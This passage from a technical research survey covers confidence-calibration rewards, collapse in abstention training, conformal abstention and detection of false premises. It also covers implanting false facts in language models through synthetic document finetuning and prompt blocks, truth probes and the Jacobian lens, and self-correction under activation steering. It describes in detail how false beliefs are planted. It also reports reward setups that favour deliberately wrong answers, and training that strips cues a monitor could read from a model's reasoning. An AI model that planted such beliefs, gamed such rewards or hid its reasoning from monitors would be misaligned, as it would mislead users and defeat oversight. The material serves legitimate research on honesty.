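A larger confidence penalty can reward deliberately wrong answers. If the penalty is multiplied by k, an honest model earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. For k = 2 this equals p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 always earns 0, so the model scores higher by giving one to every question it would probably get wrong.

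Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared 13 reward functions on small models. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training with four of them. The first three columns cover questions with some source texts deleted, and the last covers the easiest third of a set of advanced mathematics problems.

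| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Minus squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced accuracy most, in relative terms, on hard questions, as the calculation predicts. Models trained with such rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But on a second set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty hardly changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model got right about 32% of the time. Another reward, which should have been safe in theory, lowered accuracy on the advanced problems from 53.1% to 33.1%, so a reward's incentives are only a rough guide to the results of training with it.

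Even the well-behaved reward gives a model a reason to write answers that are probably false, as long as it labels them as doubtful. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states a confidence of 10%, while "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns nothing.

### How training to abstain can collapse

A more direct method lets the model abstain during training and uses RiskEval's scoring rule as the reward, with a penalty λ for wrong answers. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reply to Kalai and colleagues that this scoring suits a rational test-taker but can ruin a model in training.

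Suppose λ is 4.5, which sets the abstention threshold at 0.82, and the model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 20% of the time on the hard half. Answering earns an average of 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one, so the model should answer only the easy half. But answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question, so refusing everything is already a large improvement over that.

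The same weights affect both halves. When training lowers the model's tendency to answer hard questions, it also lowers its tendency to answer easy ones. The gains on easy questions should eventually reverse this, but by then training may have almost no effect. If the model answers with probability a, and v is the logit behind that probability, each training step changes v in proportion to

a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

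Here m is the average gain from answering, v₀ is the logit before training, and β is the strength of the anchor, a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. It multiplies both the reward and the anchor, so once the model refuses nearly everything, neither can get it to answer more often. Meanwhile, the average reward has risen from −1.5 toward 0, which looks like steady progress in the training log.

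Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tracked 500 questions that the model usually answered correctly. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

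A model that has stopped answering can recover, though slowly. Qwen2.5-7B also stopped answering within ten steps, and its average probability of answering stayed near zero for about 6,000 more. That probability then rose, and was 0.65 by the end.

Training can also get stuck at the other extreme, where the model never abstains. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used an equivalent scoring rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one −τ, where τ is the confidence threshold. Training compares eight responses to the same question with one another. If all eight are answers, raising τ lowers every score equally, so the comparison does not change, and the model learns which answers are right but not when to abstain. If all eight are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing.

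Some popular training methods also divide each reward by the spread of rewards within the group, which can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. If seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong, the wrong answer's adjusted score is −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. Che and colleagues point out that training then behaves as if the penalty were 1, so the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

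Che and colleagues prevent the collapse by removing the option to abstain during training. The model must answer every question and produce a confidence score, much as in Damani and colleagues' method, and a threshold applies only once the model is in use. With this training, the 1.5-billion-weight model's answers passed the threshold on 78–81% of the questions it could answer, up from 47%. The researchers used a probe to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they did not test whether a model can learn to report it in words.

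Another option is to vary the reward for abstaining by question. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases this reward on how often the model's other attempts at the question were right. If one of four attempts was right, abstaining earns about +0.31. If three were right, it earns about −0.31, which penalizes needless abstentions. A right answer always earns at least as much as abstaining, and a wrong answer always earns less. The method lowered average calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three question sets. It gives no training signal when the model abstains on every attempt.

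The collapse also depends on the training questions. Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions on which answering everything loses points, and had the model choose in its first token whether to answer or refuse. If answering everything earns points on average, the collapse they describe should not occur.

### Training the decision or selecting the answers

Two studies from October 2026 compared training a model to abstain with leaving the decision to a separate component. Terven and colleagues trained 12 versions of Qwen3-14B to answer or abstain at a stated confidence threshold, using four variants of reinforcement learning. They also trained a selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, to estimate whether an answer is right. They trained it on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions, then calibrated its estimates on 500 more.

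The table gives averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. A system that always abstains scores zero. The calibrated filter uses the original model's probability that its answer is true, adjusted to match how often it was right.

| | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
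| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.043 | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. It also answered less often when the stakes were higher, with the share of questions answered falling from about 41% to 21% as the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85. In the best reinforcement learning variant, that share fell by only 2 points, which resembles the weak response to penalties in RiskEval.

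The comparison favors the selector, because it learned from 2,000 questions and the reinforcement learning runs used only 504. Results also varied too much between runs of the same variant to show which variant works best. On NQ-Open, a question set not used in training, every method scored worse than always abstaining. Strict grading explains part of that result. The researchers reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Correcting those labels brought the selector's score to −0.004.

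Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, examined why abstention training sometimes looks better than selection. They compared methods only when each answered the same share of questions. Without that restriction, a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% right looks safer than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, although the second might do just as well on its most confident 5%.

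They first tested TruthRL, a training method that gives +1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for errors. Of the questions the TruthRL model declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. Choosing which questions to decline by how much the meaning of repeated answers varied worked just as well, at 84.6%. TruthRL's advantage came from training that also corrected some answers, for a net gain equal to about 5% of the questions it answered.

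The researchers therefore trained models only for accuracy, then used a probe on the models' internal states to decide which answers to withhold. Averaged over three models and three question sets, the error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention methods. The probe method beat TruthRL only on Qwen3-8B, by 5 points, and did slightly worse on the other two models.

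The more dependable advantage of an outside rule is that a developer can change its threshold at any time. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining moved the share of questions it answered by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases. TruthRL did not collapse in these tests, but its models could not be tuned to different stakes.

Both studies suggest that developers should train the model to answer well and let a separate component decide when to withhold an answer. The evidence comes from testing models with up to 14 billion parameters on short factual questions, so it may not apply to frontier models.

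### Conformal abstention

A calibrated threshold comes with no guarantee about errors. Conformal abstention chooses the cut-off in a way that provides one.

1. Run the model on held-out questions with known answers. For each, record an uncertainty score and whether the answer was right.
2. Sort the answers from least to most uncertain and choose the loosest cut-off at which (wrong answers released + 1) / (number of questions + 1) is no higher than the target error rate. The added 1s account for the new question, whose answer could also be wrong.
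3. For each new question, release the answer if its uncertainty score is at or below the cut-off, and abstain otherwise.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 99 held-out questions right and 29 wrong, and the target is 10%. The cut-off can release at most nine wrong answers, because (9 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.10. If the tenth wrong answer ranks 61st by score, the cut-off is the 60th score, which releases 51 right answers and nine wrong ones.

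The guarantee is that a new question has at most a 10% chance of receiving a wrong answer. Abstentions count as successes, so the error rate among released answers can be higher. In the example it is 9 out of 60, or 15%.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that users care more about the released answers. Their method fixes the share of questions to answer instead. With 99 held-out questions and a target of 60%, the cut-off is again the 60th score, and the model will answer a new question with a probability between 60% and 61%. They then derive a minimum accuracy for the released answers. In the example it is

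(51/71) / 0.61 × (70/99) ≈ 0.83

which is slightly below the 85% accuracy (51 of 60) on the held-out questions. This second guarantee is not strict, because the formula treats 70/99 as the exact probability that the model answers a new question correctly. It is only an estimate, and with 99 questions it has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. Across six question sets, the method reached an average accuracy of 75% on released answers, so a quarter of them were still wrong.

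The 10% guarantee holds even when the uncertainty score is poor, but the system becomes less useful. If the scores were random, the cut-off in the example would release only about 31 answers instead of 60. A misconception that the model repeats with high confidence will also pass the cut-off every time, because the guarantee limits how often such cases occur across all questions and does not cover any particular question.

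The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same source as the held-out ones, and it fails when they don't. Terven and colleagues' calibrated filter depends on a similar assumption, although it is not conformal. With a threshold of 0.65, at most about 35% of the answers it released should have been wrong. The error rate was 23% on TriviaQA, where they calibrated it, and 63% on NQ-Open, although strict grading inflates the NQ-Open figure. A user who rewords a question until an answer gets through also breaks the assumption, because the wording then depends on the score.

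### Questions the model gets wrong and questions with no answer

A confidence threshold does not distinguish between two failures: answering a sensible question wrongly and answering a question that has no right answer, for instance because it rests on a false premise. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether the same signal detects both in five models with 2 to 14 billion weights.

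Output confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well (AUROC 0.64–0.84) but barely separated answerable from unanswerable questions (0.54–0.67). Probes on the internal state separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly (0.97–0.99). However, the unanswerable questions in this set were often philosophical and used different words, and a classifier based only on the questions' wording reached 0.87.

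Wagner's better test used questions posted on Reddit, half of which rested on a false premise. Predicting false premises from the wording alone gave an AUROC of only 0.59. Output confidence was close to guessing, at 0.50–0.58, so the models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.43–0.67, and probes trained on the internal state gave 0.69–0.73. The internal state contains some information about false premises that is missing from the output, but far less than the first test suggested.

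A confidence filter can miss a false premise altogether, which matters for known-false content. Conformal abstention would count these failures only if the held-out questions included false premises and answers that accepted them were scored as errors. Even then, it could meet its target only by withholding many good answers.

Wagner therefore uses two thresholds, one for whether the question has an answer and one for whether the model's answer is right. On the first set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B could keep 75% of its correct answers while meeting a 15% limit on answering unanswerable questions and a loose 50% limit on wrong answers. With a single confidence threshold, it could keep 31% under the same limits. The Reddit questions were much harder. Four of the five models met a 15% limit on answering questions with false premises, but they answered at most a quarter of those with sound premises.

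Abstaining also leaves a false premise uncorrected. When Wagner told a model to check premises instead of abstaining, the model challenged sound and false premises alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Giving the instruction only when a probe flagged the question tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

Confidence rewards have a related problem with such questions. The model could respond that there is not enough information, with a stated confidence of 100%, or guess, with a stated confidence near 0%. Tan and colleagues leave open whether training should encourage the first response or the second.

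### What happens to the false answer

Abstention training teaches the model itself to decline, so no separate component has to step in. But it rewards the model for abstaining, not for removing the answer it would otherwise have written. The refusing model in Che and colleagues' study could still answer correctly when forced to, so its refusals had hidden its knowledge without erasing it. False answers may persist in the same way. TruthRL also corrected some wrong answers, but that came from the part of its reward given for correct answers.

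Training with calibration rewards also changes the model's weights, but the model still gives the doubtful answer, along with a low confidence score. Either a rule then withholds answers that score below a threshold, or the reader decides whether to act on them.

Selectors, conformal cut-offs, the outside rule in RiskEval and the classifier that reads the commit-abstain circuit all leave the model unchanged. With a selector or a conformal cut-off, the model still writes the full false answer, and the filter hides it. That may be enough for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. But an agent that works in many steps can read its own earlier text, so a filter on its final reply would not stop it from using a false claim along the way. The filter would have to check each claim before the agent builds on it or acts.

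## False facts deliberately implanted in a model

To test whether a model acts on a falsehood, researchers must first establish which claims the model represents as false, which is often the hardest part. Implanting a false fact makes this easier because the researchers know that the fact is false and how it entered the model. They can then check every answer for signs of the fact and compare the model with a copy that never received it.

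Researchers who implant a false fact in a model still have to find out whether the model believes it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that testing an implanted belief is much the same problem as testing any other. The model may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts.

### How synthetic document finetuning works

Synthetic document finetuning is further training on generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false facts in Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time:

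1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. One fact was that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022, when in reality they rejected the amendment. The description gave a margin of 52% to 48%, credited rural turnout and told of a six-week ban that followed.
2. A language model listed types of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, then proposed, wrote and revised specific documents of each type. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per fact.
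3. The researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model brought up the fact in conversations that had little to do with it.
4. They trained the model to predict the text of the documents, much as in its original training, but not the marker itself.

Models trained only on paraphrases of the description used the fact much less in related reasoning than models trained on more varied documents, though they repeated it about as well when asked directly.

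Slocum and colleagues compared this method with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions given before a conversation) for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which finds a layer where the model stores an association, such as the one between cakes and an oven temperature of 350°F. It then calculates a small change to the weights that replaces 350 with 450 and leaves a large set of other facts unchanged.

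The 24 facts fell into four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Events before the model's training data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Events after the training data ends | 5 | An uprising against Syria's President Assad failed in December 2024 |

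The last class is a weak test. The researchers reversed surprising news events, so the false version often sounded more likely than the truth, and the original model already tended to agree with it. At least one of the five facts in this class, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, really happened as the paper lists it.

How well an implant worked depended largely on how plausible the false fact was. On most tests, the probability that the original model gave the false option in a two-way choice explained about 60% of the variation between facts.

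### Measuring belief depth

Belief depth is how much an implanted fact resembles real knowledge in the way the model uses it, responds to challenges to it, and represents it internally.

To test whether the models used the false facts, the researchers gave them tasks that depended on a fact without mentioning it. A model with the false cake fact had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false version or the true one. The researchers excluded ambiguous responses, so each result is a share of the clear responses.

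Prompted and finetuned models both used most of the implanted facts in such tasks, though they used the egregious ones less. Direct editing with AlphaEdit mostly failed because the method needs a short subject and a short object, and a story is hard to break into such pairs. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment, and a sentence that does is too long for a clean edit. The failure is therefore due more to the difficulty of breaking up stories than to any weakness in AlphaEdit's ability to change a single association.

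You can't tell whether a model believes an implanted fact or is only going along with it from how well it uses the fact, because prompted models did about as well as finetuned ones. Prompting and finetuning gave different results when the researchers challenged the fact.

### Warning the model that it learned something false

One challenge used a system prompt that began "You were just finetuned on something false," followed by an instruction to answer from what the model actually believed, using common sense and first principles. Models given the false fact in a prompt mostly dropped it, while models finetuned on it mostly kept it. The main exception was egregiously false facts. When asked about the Kansas vote, the prompted model replied that voters had defeated the amendment, but the finetuned model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

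The warning helped the prompted model more because the suspect claim was in its prompt and the true result was in its unchanged weights. The finetuned model had no indication of which of its many beliefs was wrong.

A model may not be able to work this out by recalling its recent training. Models finetuned without the marker and the web pages sometimes named the implanted fact when asked what false information they had learned, but they named it about as often when asked what true information they had learned. They recalled the fact easily but showed no sign of recognizing it as false.

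Finetuned models also held on to most implanted facts through a four-turn debate with another model, whereas prompted models often lost such debates. But the opposing arguments were sometimes poor. In the Kansas debate, the opponent objected that a win that narrow could not have had such immediate legal effects, which is no evidence that the amendment failed. Belief in the implanted facts fell substantially, however, when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. A search result that supported the falsehood swayed the original model about as easily, so this drop reflects trust in the source more than recognition of the error.

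Longer reasoning did not help either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. One transcript included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but the final answer was still 450°F.

A finetuned model could in principle be pretending to believe the implanted facts. To check this, the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend the facts were true, then put both models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. The model told to pretend abandoned subtle facts and earlier events much more often than the finetuned one. This is good evidence that finetuning does more than teach a model to play a role, at least for plausible facts.

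### What truth probes detect

The researchers next trained truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. In most cases the probes classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Egregious facts were again the exception.

Prompting was as effective as finetuning at making these probes label false facts true, even though a warning was enough to make a prompted model abandon the false fact. A probe that labels a claim true may therefore be detecting what the model would currently assert. The probe in *Not One Belief* behaved this way when a user talked the model into another answer.

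A stricter test checked whether any direction in the model's internal state separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama-3.1-8B and added 20 topics they had not touched. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe caught most of the false implants, but it missed every event from after the training data ended and three of the five from before.

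The probe's detection of a false implant does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and the probe relied partly on features related to how normal or unusual something is. It also relied on a feature that responds to hypothetical scenarios. Including true implants kept the probe from simply detecting synthetic training, but the documents for false facts may still have expressed surprise more often than those for true ones.

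### The inverse-cube law of gravity

The case closest to knowing without acting is the false law of gravity. Newton's law and the implanted version are

real: F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

implanted: F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r³

where F is the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter under the real law and to an eighth under the false one.

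A model has enough general knowledge to reject the false law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Objects at the Earth's surface accelerate at 9.8 m/s², and the Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's center. Under the real inverse-square law, the Moon's acceleration is 9.8/60², or about 0.0027 m/s², which matches its 27-day orbit. Under the false law, the acceleration would be 9.8/60³, which is 60 times smaller, and an orbit at that distance would take √60 times as long, or about 211 days.

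After finetuning, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. The law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was false in it, the model identified the law.

By that test, the model knew the law was false and acted on it anyway. This resembles the Tesla example, except that the Tesla date came from a user who wanted the task done as written. The false law came from the model's own weights, and a physics problem gives the model no reason to use the wrong formula.

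The critique test partly gives the answer away, because it tells the model that the text contains something false. But the same request failed in the Kansas case, where the finetuned model expressed a muddled doubt about whether the six-week ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The hint was enough only when the model had strong knowledge that contradicted the implanted fact. In some cases, telling the model that a different model had written the text also helped, although the text was one of its own answers.

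Other results suggest that the real law was still available. Egregious facts did worst on the standard probes, and they also did badly when a model had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false versions. A later critique cannot settle what the model represented while it was solving the physics problems. It may have registered the implanted law as false and used it anyway, or it may have registered the falsehood only when a question prompted the comparison.

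### Documents that say they are false

A model can also recognise that a document is untrustworthy and still learn false facts from training on it. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the warning listed the false details. The models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy when asked directly, but the warnings weakened their belief only in the egregious false facts.

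*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B. One set of documents described the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and warned repeatedly that the story was false. Models recognised the claim as false when the documents were in the prompt. But training on such documents raised the average belief rate across a set of invented claims from 2.5% to 88.6%.

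The trained models also reasoned from the false claim that Sheeran had won the race. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, when a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds asked who would win a race against Sheeran, the models predicted that Sheeran would win easily. Corrections that named the real winner, Noah Lyles, reduced belief in the false claims more than general warnings did, but it still averaged 39.9%.

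One likely reason is that training makes every sentence in a document more probable. The model learns a warning at the top as just another sentence, and nothing in the procedure makes it treat the rest of the document differently.

Slocum and colleagues found a way to block the effect. They trained a model on conversations whose system prompt said the facts were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model stopped asserting them. They suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers. If so, a model can learn to state a falsehood on request without coming to believe it, as long as the training presents the falsehood as pretense.

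### False facts placed in the prompt

Finetuning a separate model for every false fact is slow, and prompting produces shallow beliefs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to combine the two. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, and before each document they put a marked block that stated the fact. They wanted a single model to treat any fact in that block as something it already knew.

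They also included documents about true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the block as a sign that a fact was false. Ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant block taught the model to ignore the block when it did not matter.

The study measures the belief rate, which is the share of answers that follow the false fact without mentioning the block or the prompt, either in the answer or in the model's written reasoning. An answer does not count as belief if the model writes "the provided facts state" before using the fact.

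The original model often fails on this point. In one test with 80 false facts, it used the false fact in 30% of its answers, but it usually cited the prompt as the source. It used the fact without citing the prompt in only 8% of its answers. Attributing a falsehood to the prompt is much less harmful than stating it as the model's own knowledge.

Training raised the belief rate on simple questions about facts that the model had not seen in training. The rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 facts added roughly as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

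These rates probably include some answers that cite the prompt. Elsewhere in the study, the rate without citations was about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. For false claims that other people had written or edited, taken from two public datasets, the equivalent figures were about 0.16 and 0.6.

Trained models often presented the fact as a memory. When a block stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this and calculated the company's age from it. Some successes were less convincing. When a question asked how many years separated the founding of Facebook from the creation of Python "based on this account", the model's reasoning referred to "the given account", but the judge still counted the answer as belief without citation.

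The method worked less well on a larger model. After training, Qwen3.6-27B followed about 90% of the facts, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt, and it mostly treated the block as information it had been given.

### Reading falsity with the Jacobian lens

The researchers read a trained model's internal state with the Jacobian lens (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*) to check whether the model still represents the fact as false. The lens turns an internal state from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

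A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each slope gives how much one number changes when another rises slightly. Suppose that raising one number in a middle layer by 0.1 raises a later score for the word "false" by 0.2 in one text and by 0.4 in another. The slopes are 2 and 4, and their average is 3. If that number is currently 0.5, it adds about 1.5 to the lens's score for "false". The full calculation covers every number and every word at once:

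J = average of (change in the final layer's state / change in the middle layer's state)

word probabilities = softmax(W × normalize(J × h))

Here h is the middle layer's state, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into logits. Softmax converts logits to probabilities. Averaging over many texts and later positions identifies words that the state tends to favor across different sentences.

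The researchers took the lens's top ten words at every token and layer and counted how many were on a list of English and Chinese terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". In the original model, the count for false facts averaged 0.534, or about one such word in every two lists. After training, it averaged 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones, so the difference had practically disappeared.

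A separate set of models, each finetuned on a single fact using the older method, gave a reading of 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for the false facts implanted in other models. They were also worse in general at judging what is real. When asked whether invented things such as the "Ondari River" were real, they gave an average probability of 34%, compared with 1% for the original model and 12% for the model trained on facts in the prompt.

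To check whether the readings were low because the lens no longer fitted the trained models, the researchers fitted a new lens to each one and got the same result. They also placed false statements in the prompt without the marked block. The original model's reading was 1.74 and the trained models' readings were 0.31 to 0.34, compared with at most 0.01 inside the block. The trained models could therefore still register some falsehoods in a form that the lens detects, but less strongly than the original model.

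Even so, the lens only detects what a model is disposed to put into words. An editing step had removed hedging and any hint of the truth from the training documents, so the model had practised writing thousands of documents that expressed no doubt. This practice could lower the lens's reading even if another part of the internal state still marked the fact as false. The lens was also rough, because the researchers fitted it on only 24 short texts, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand prompts.

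### When training targets the measure

To stop the model from citing the prompt, the researchers added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded an answer only if it followed the false fact and never named the prompt as the source. This criterion is almost exactly their definition of the belief rate. They warn that a model could earn the reward by no longer mentioning the prompt, without believing the fact any more than before. They also warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

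In one failed run with a higher learning rate, the model wrote almost no reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0. Nothing left in its reasoning could reveal the prompt.

The lens reading was already close to zero after the document training, so the reward did not cause its fall. But the lens detects words that the model is inclined to write, so training a model to keep certain thoughts out of its text may also affect the reading. A measure that is not used in training and does not depend on the model's choice of words would be a better check.

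### Following a falsehood and no longer registering it

An original model and a model trained on a false fact can give identical answers based on that fact, but they fail for different reasons. When the original Qwen3-8B goes along with a false fact in its prompt, signs of falsity are still present. A monitor could read them, and a simple objection from the user nearly always makes the model give up the fact. In the trained model, little of this signal remains for a monitor to read. If it is really gone, using the fact is a failure of knowledge, and teaching the model to act on its doubts would not help.

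The lens readings support this distinction only in part. After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to keep a fact through two rebuttals if the lens gave that fact a higher falsity reading. The reading separated facts the model never kept from facts it kept at least sometimes with an AUROC of 0.79. Before reinforcement learning, the model also abandoned about half of its facts under the same pressure, but the AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing. Something other than the readable sign of falsity must have determined which facts it gave up at that stage.

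The two kinds of failure may not be sharply distinct. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear beliefs that are easy to check. The gravity model fits that description, since it would have appeared to believe the false law if tested only on physics problems and to reject it if tested only on critiques.

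## Correcting or admitting a false statement once it has been produced

A false statement a model writes stays in the text the model reads as it continues. To correct it, the model must detect the error and then produce a better answer, and it can fail at either step. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* measured the two steps separately. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again.

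Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly at first. It endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

| | Gemma called the answer correct | Gemma called it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Changed on the second try | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| Changed to the right answer | 6 | 10 | 16 |

When Gemma identified an error, it nearly always changed its answer, but only about a third of those changes were correct. A similar share were correct when it changed an answer it had just judged to be right. Overall accuracy rose to 79.2%.

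A probe on Gemma's internal state just after the first answer predicted which wrong answers the model would flag (AUROC 0.89), although Gemma computes this state before it reads the request to check. Predicting which changes would succeed was much harder. Gemma's stated confidence predicted this at close to chance (0.52), and a probe reached only 0.61, though a probe on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.77.

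### Recovery while the disturbance continues

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied whether models can recover while they are still being steered off topic. In the trivia test, by contrast, nothing was pushing Gemma toward the wrong answer while it checked. They asked models 38 everyday questions and steered them toward an unrelated topic, using directions from a sparse autoencoder. They added the direction at every token, so the steering continued during and after any correction. For each topic, they chose a steering strength at which first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Without steering, the models averaged 88–92.

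In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. Another model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

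Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% its last attempt scored higher than its first. The four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1% of responses. The models never restarted in 7,892 unsteered responses. These figures exclude responses that drifted back to the topic without an explicit restart. They also count any improvement as a recovery, even if the final answer was poor.

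McKenzie and colleagues then tried to change how often Llama-3.3-70B recovered. They instructed the model to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting. Separately, they switched off 26 internal features that responded differently depending on whether an answer was paired with its own question or another one.

| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Restarted | Recovered | Share of restarts that helped |
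|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| Instruction to monitor itself | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |
| 26 selected features off | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| 26 random features off | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |

The instruction made restarts four times as common, and switching off the selected features cut them by a quarter. Neither much changed the share of restarts that helped. About half of the features were no more active in off-topic text than elsewhere, so they do not amount to a detector of such text. The evidence on new questions is weak, since recoveries fell from about 12 to 9 in roughly 240 responses with all 26 features off.

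Training produced the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained it on examples containing an off-topic passage, an admission of the mistake and a new attempt, using only the corrections as training targets. The model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same. This was one training method, and the researchers did not steer the model during training, so a different method might teach it to correct itself more successfully.

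### Noticing the drift and staying on topic

A model could notice the drift by detecting the disturbance in its internal state or by reading what it has written. To distinguish these possibilities, McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic openings written under steering and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts helped. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped. The off-topic text alone can therefore prompt a restart, and steering hinders both noticing and correcting the drift.

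A model might also stay on topic after a correction because of the text already on the page, since a model that has just written about probability is likely to continue doing so. The researchers tested this on 447 recoveries by scoring the text that followed under steering. The average score was 8.7 with no opening supplied, 30.4 after an on-topic opening from an unsteered response, and 54.5 for the model's own text after a correction. On-topic text thus accounts for slightly less than half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5.

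The rest may come from some internal resistance to the steering, or the model's own correction may be more helpful context than a generic opening. Selection could also explain part of it, because the model's own text came from cases that already counted as recoveries, whereas the researchers did not select the other continuations for success.

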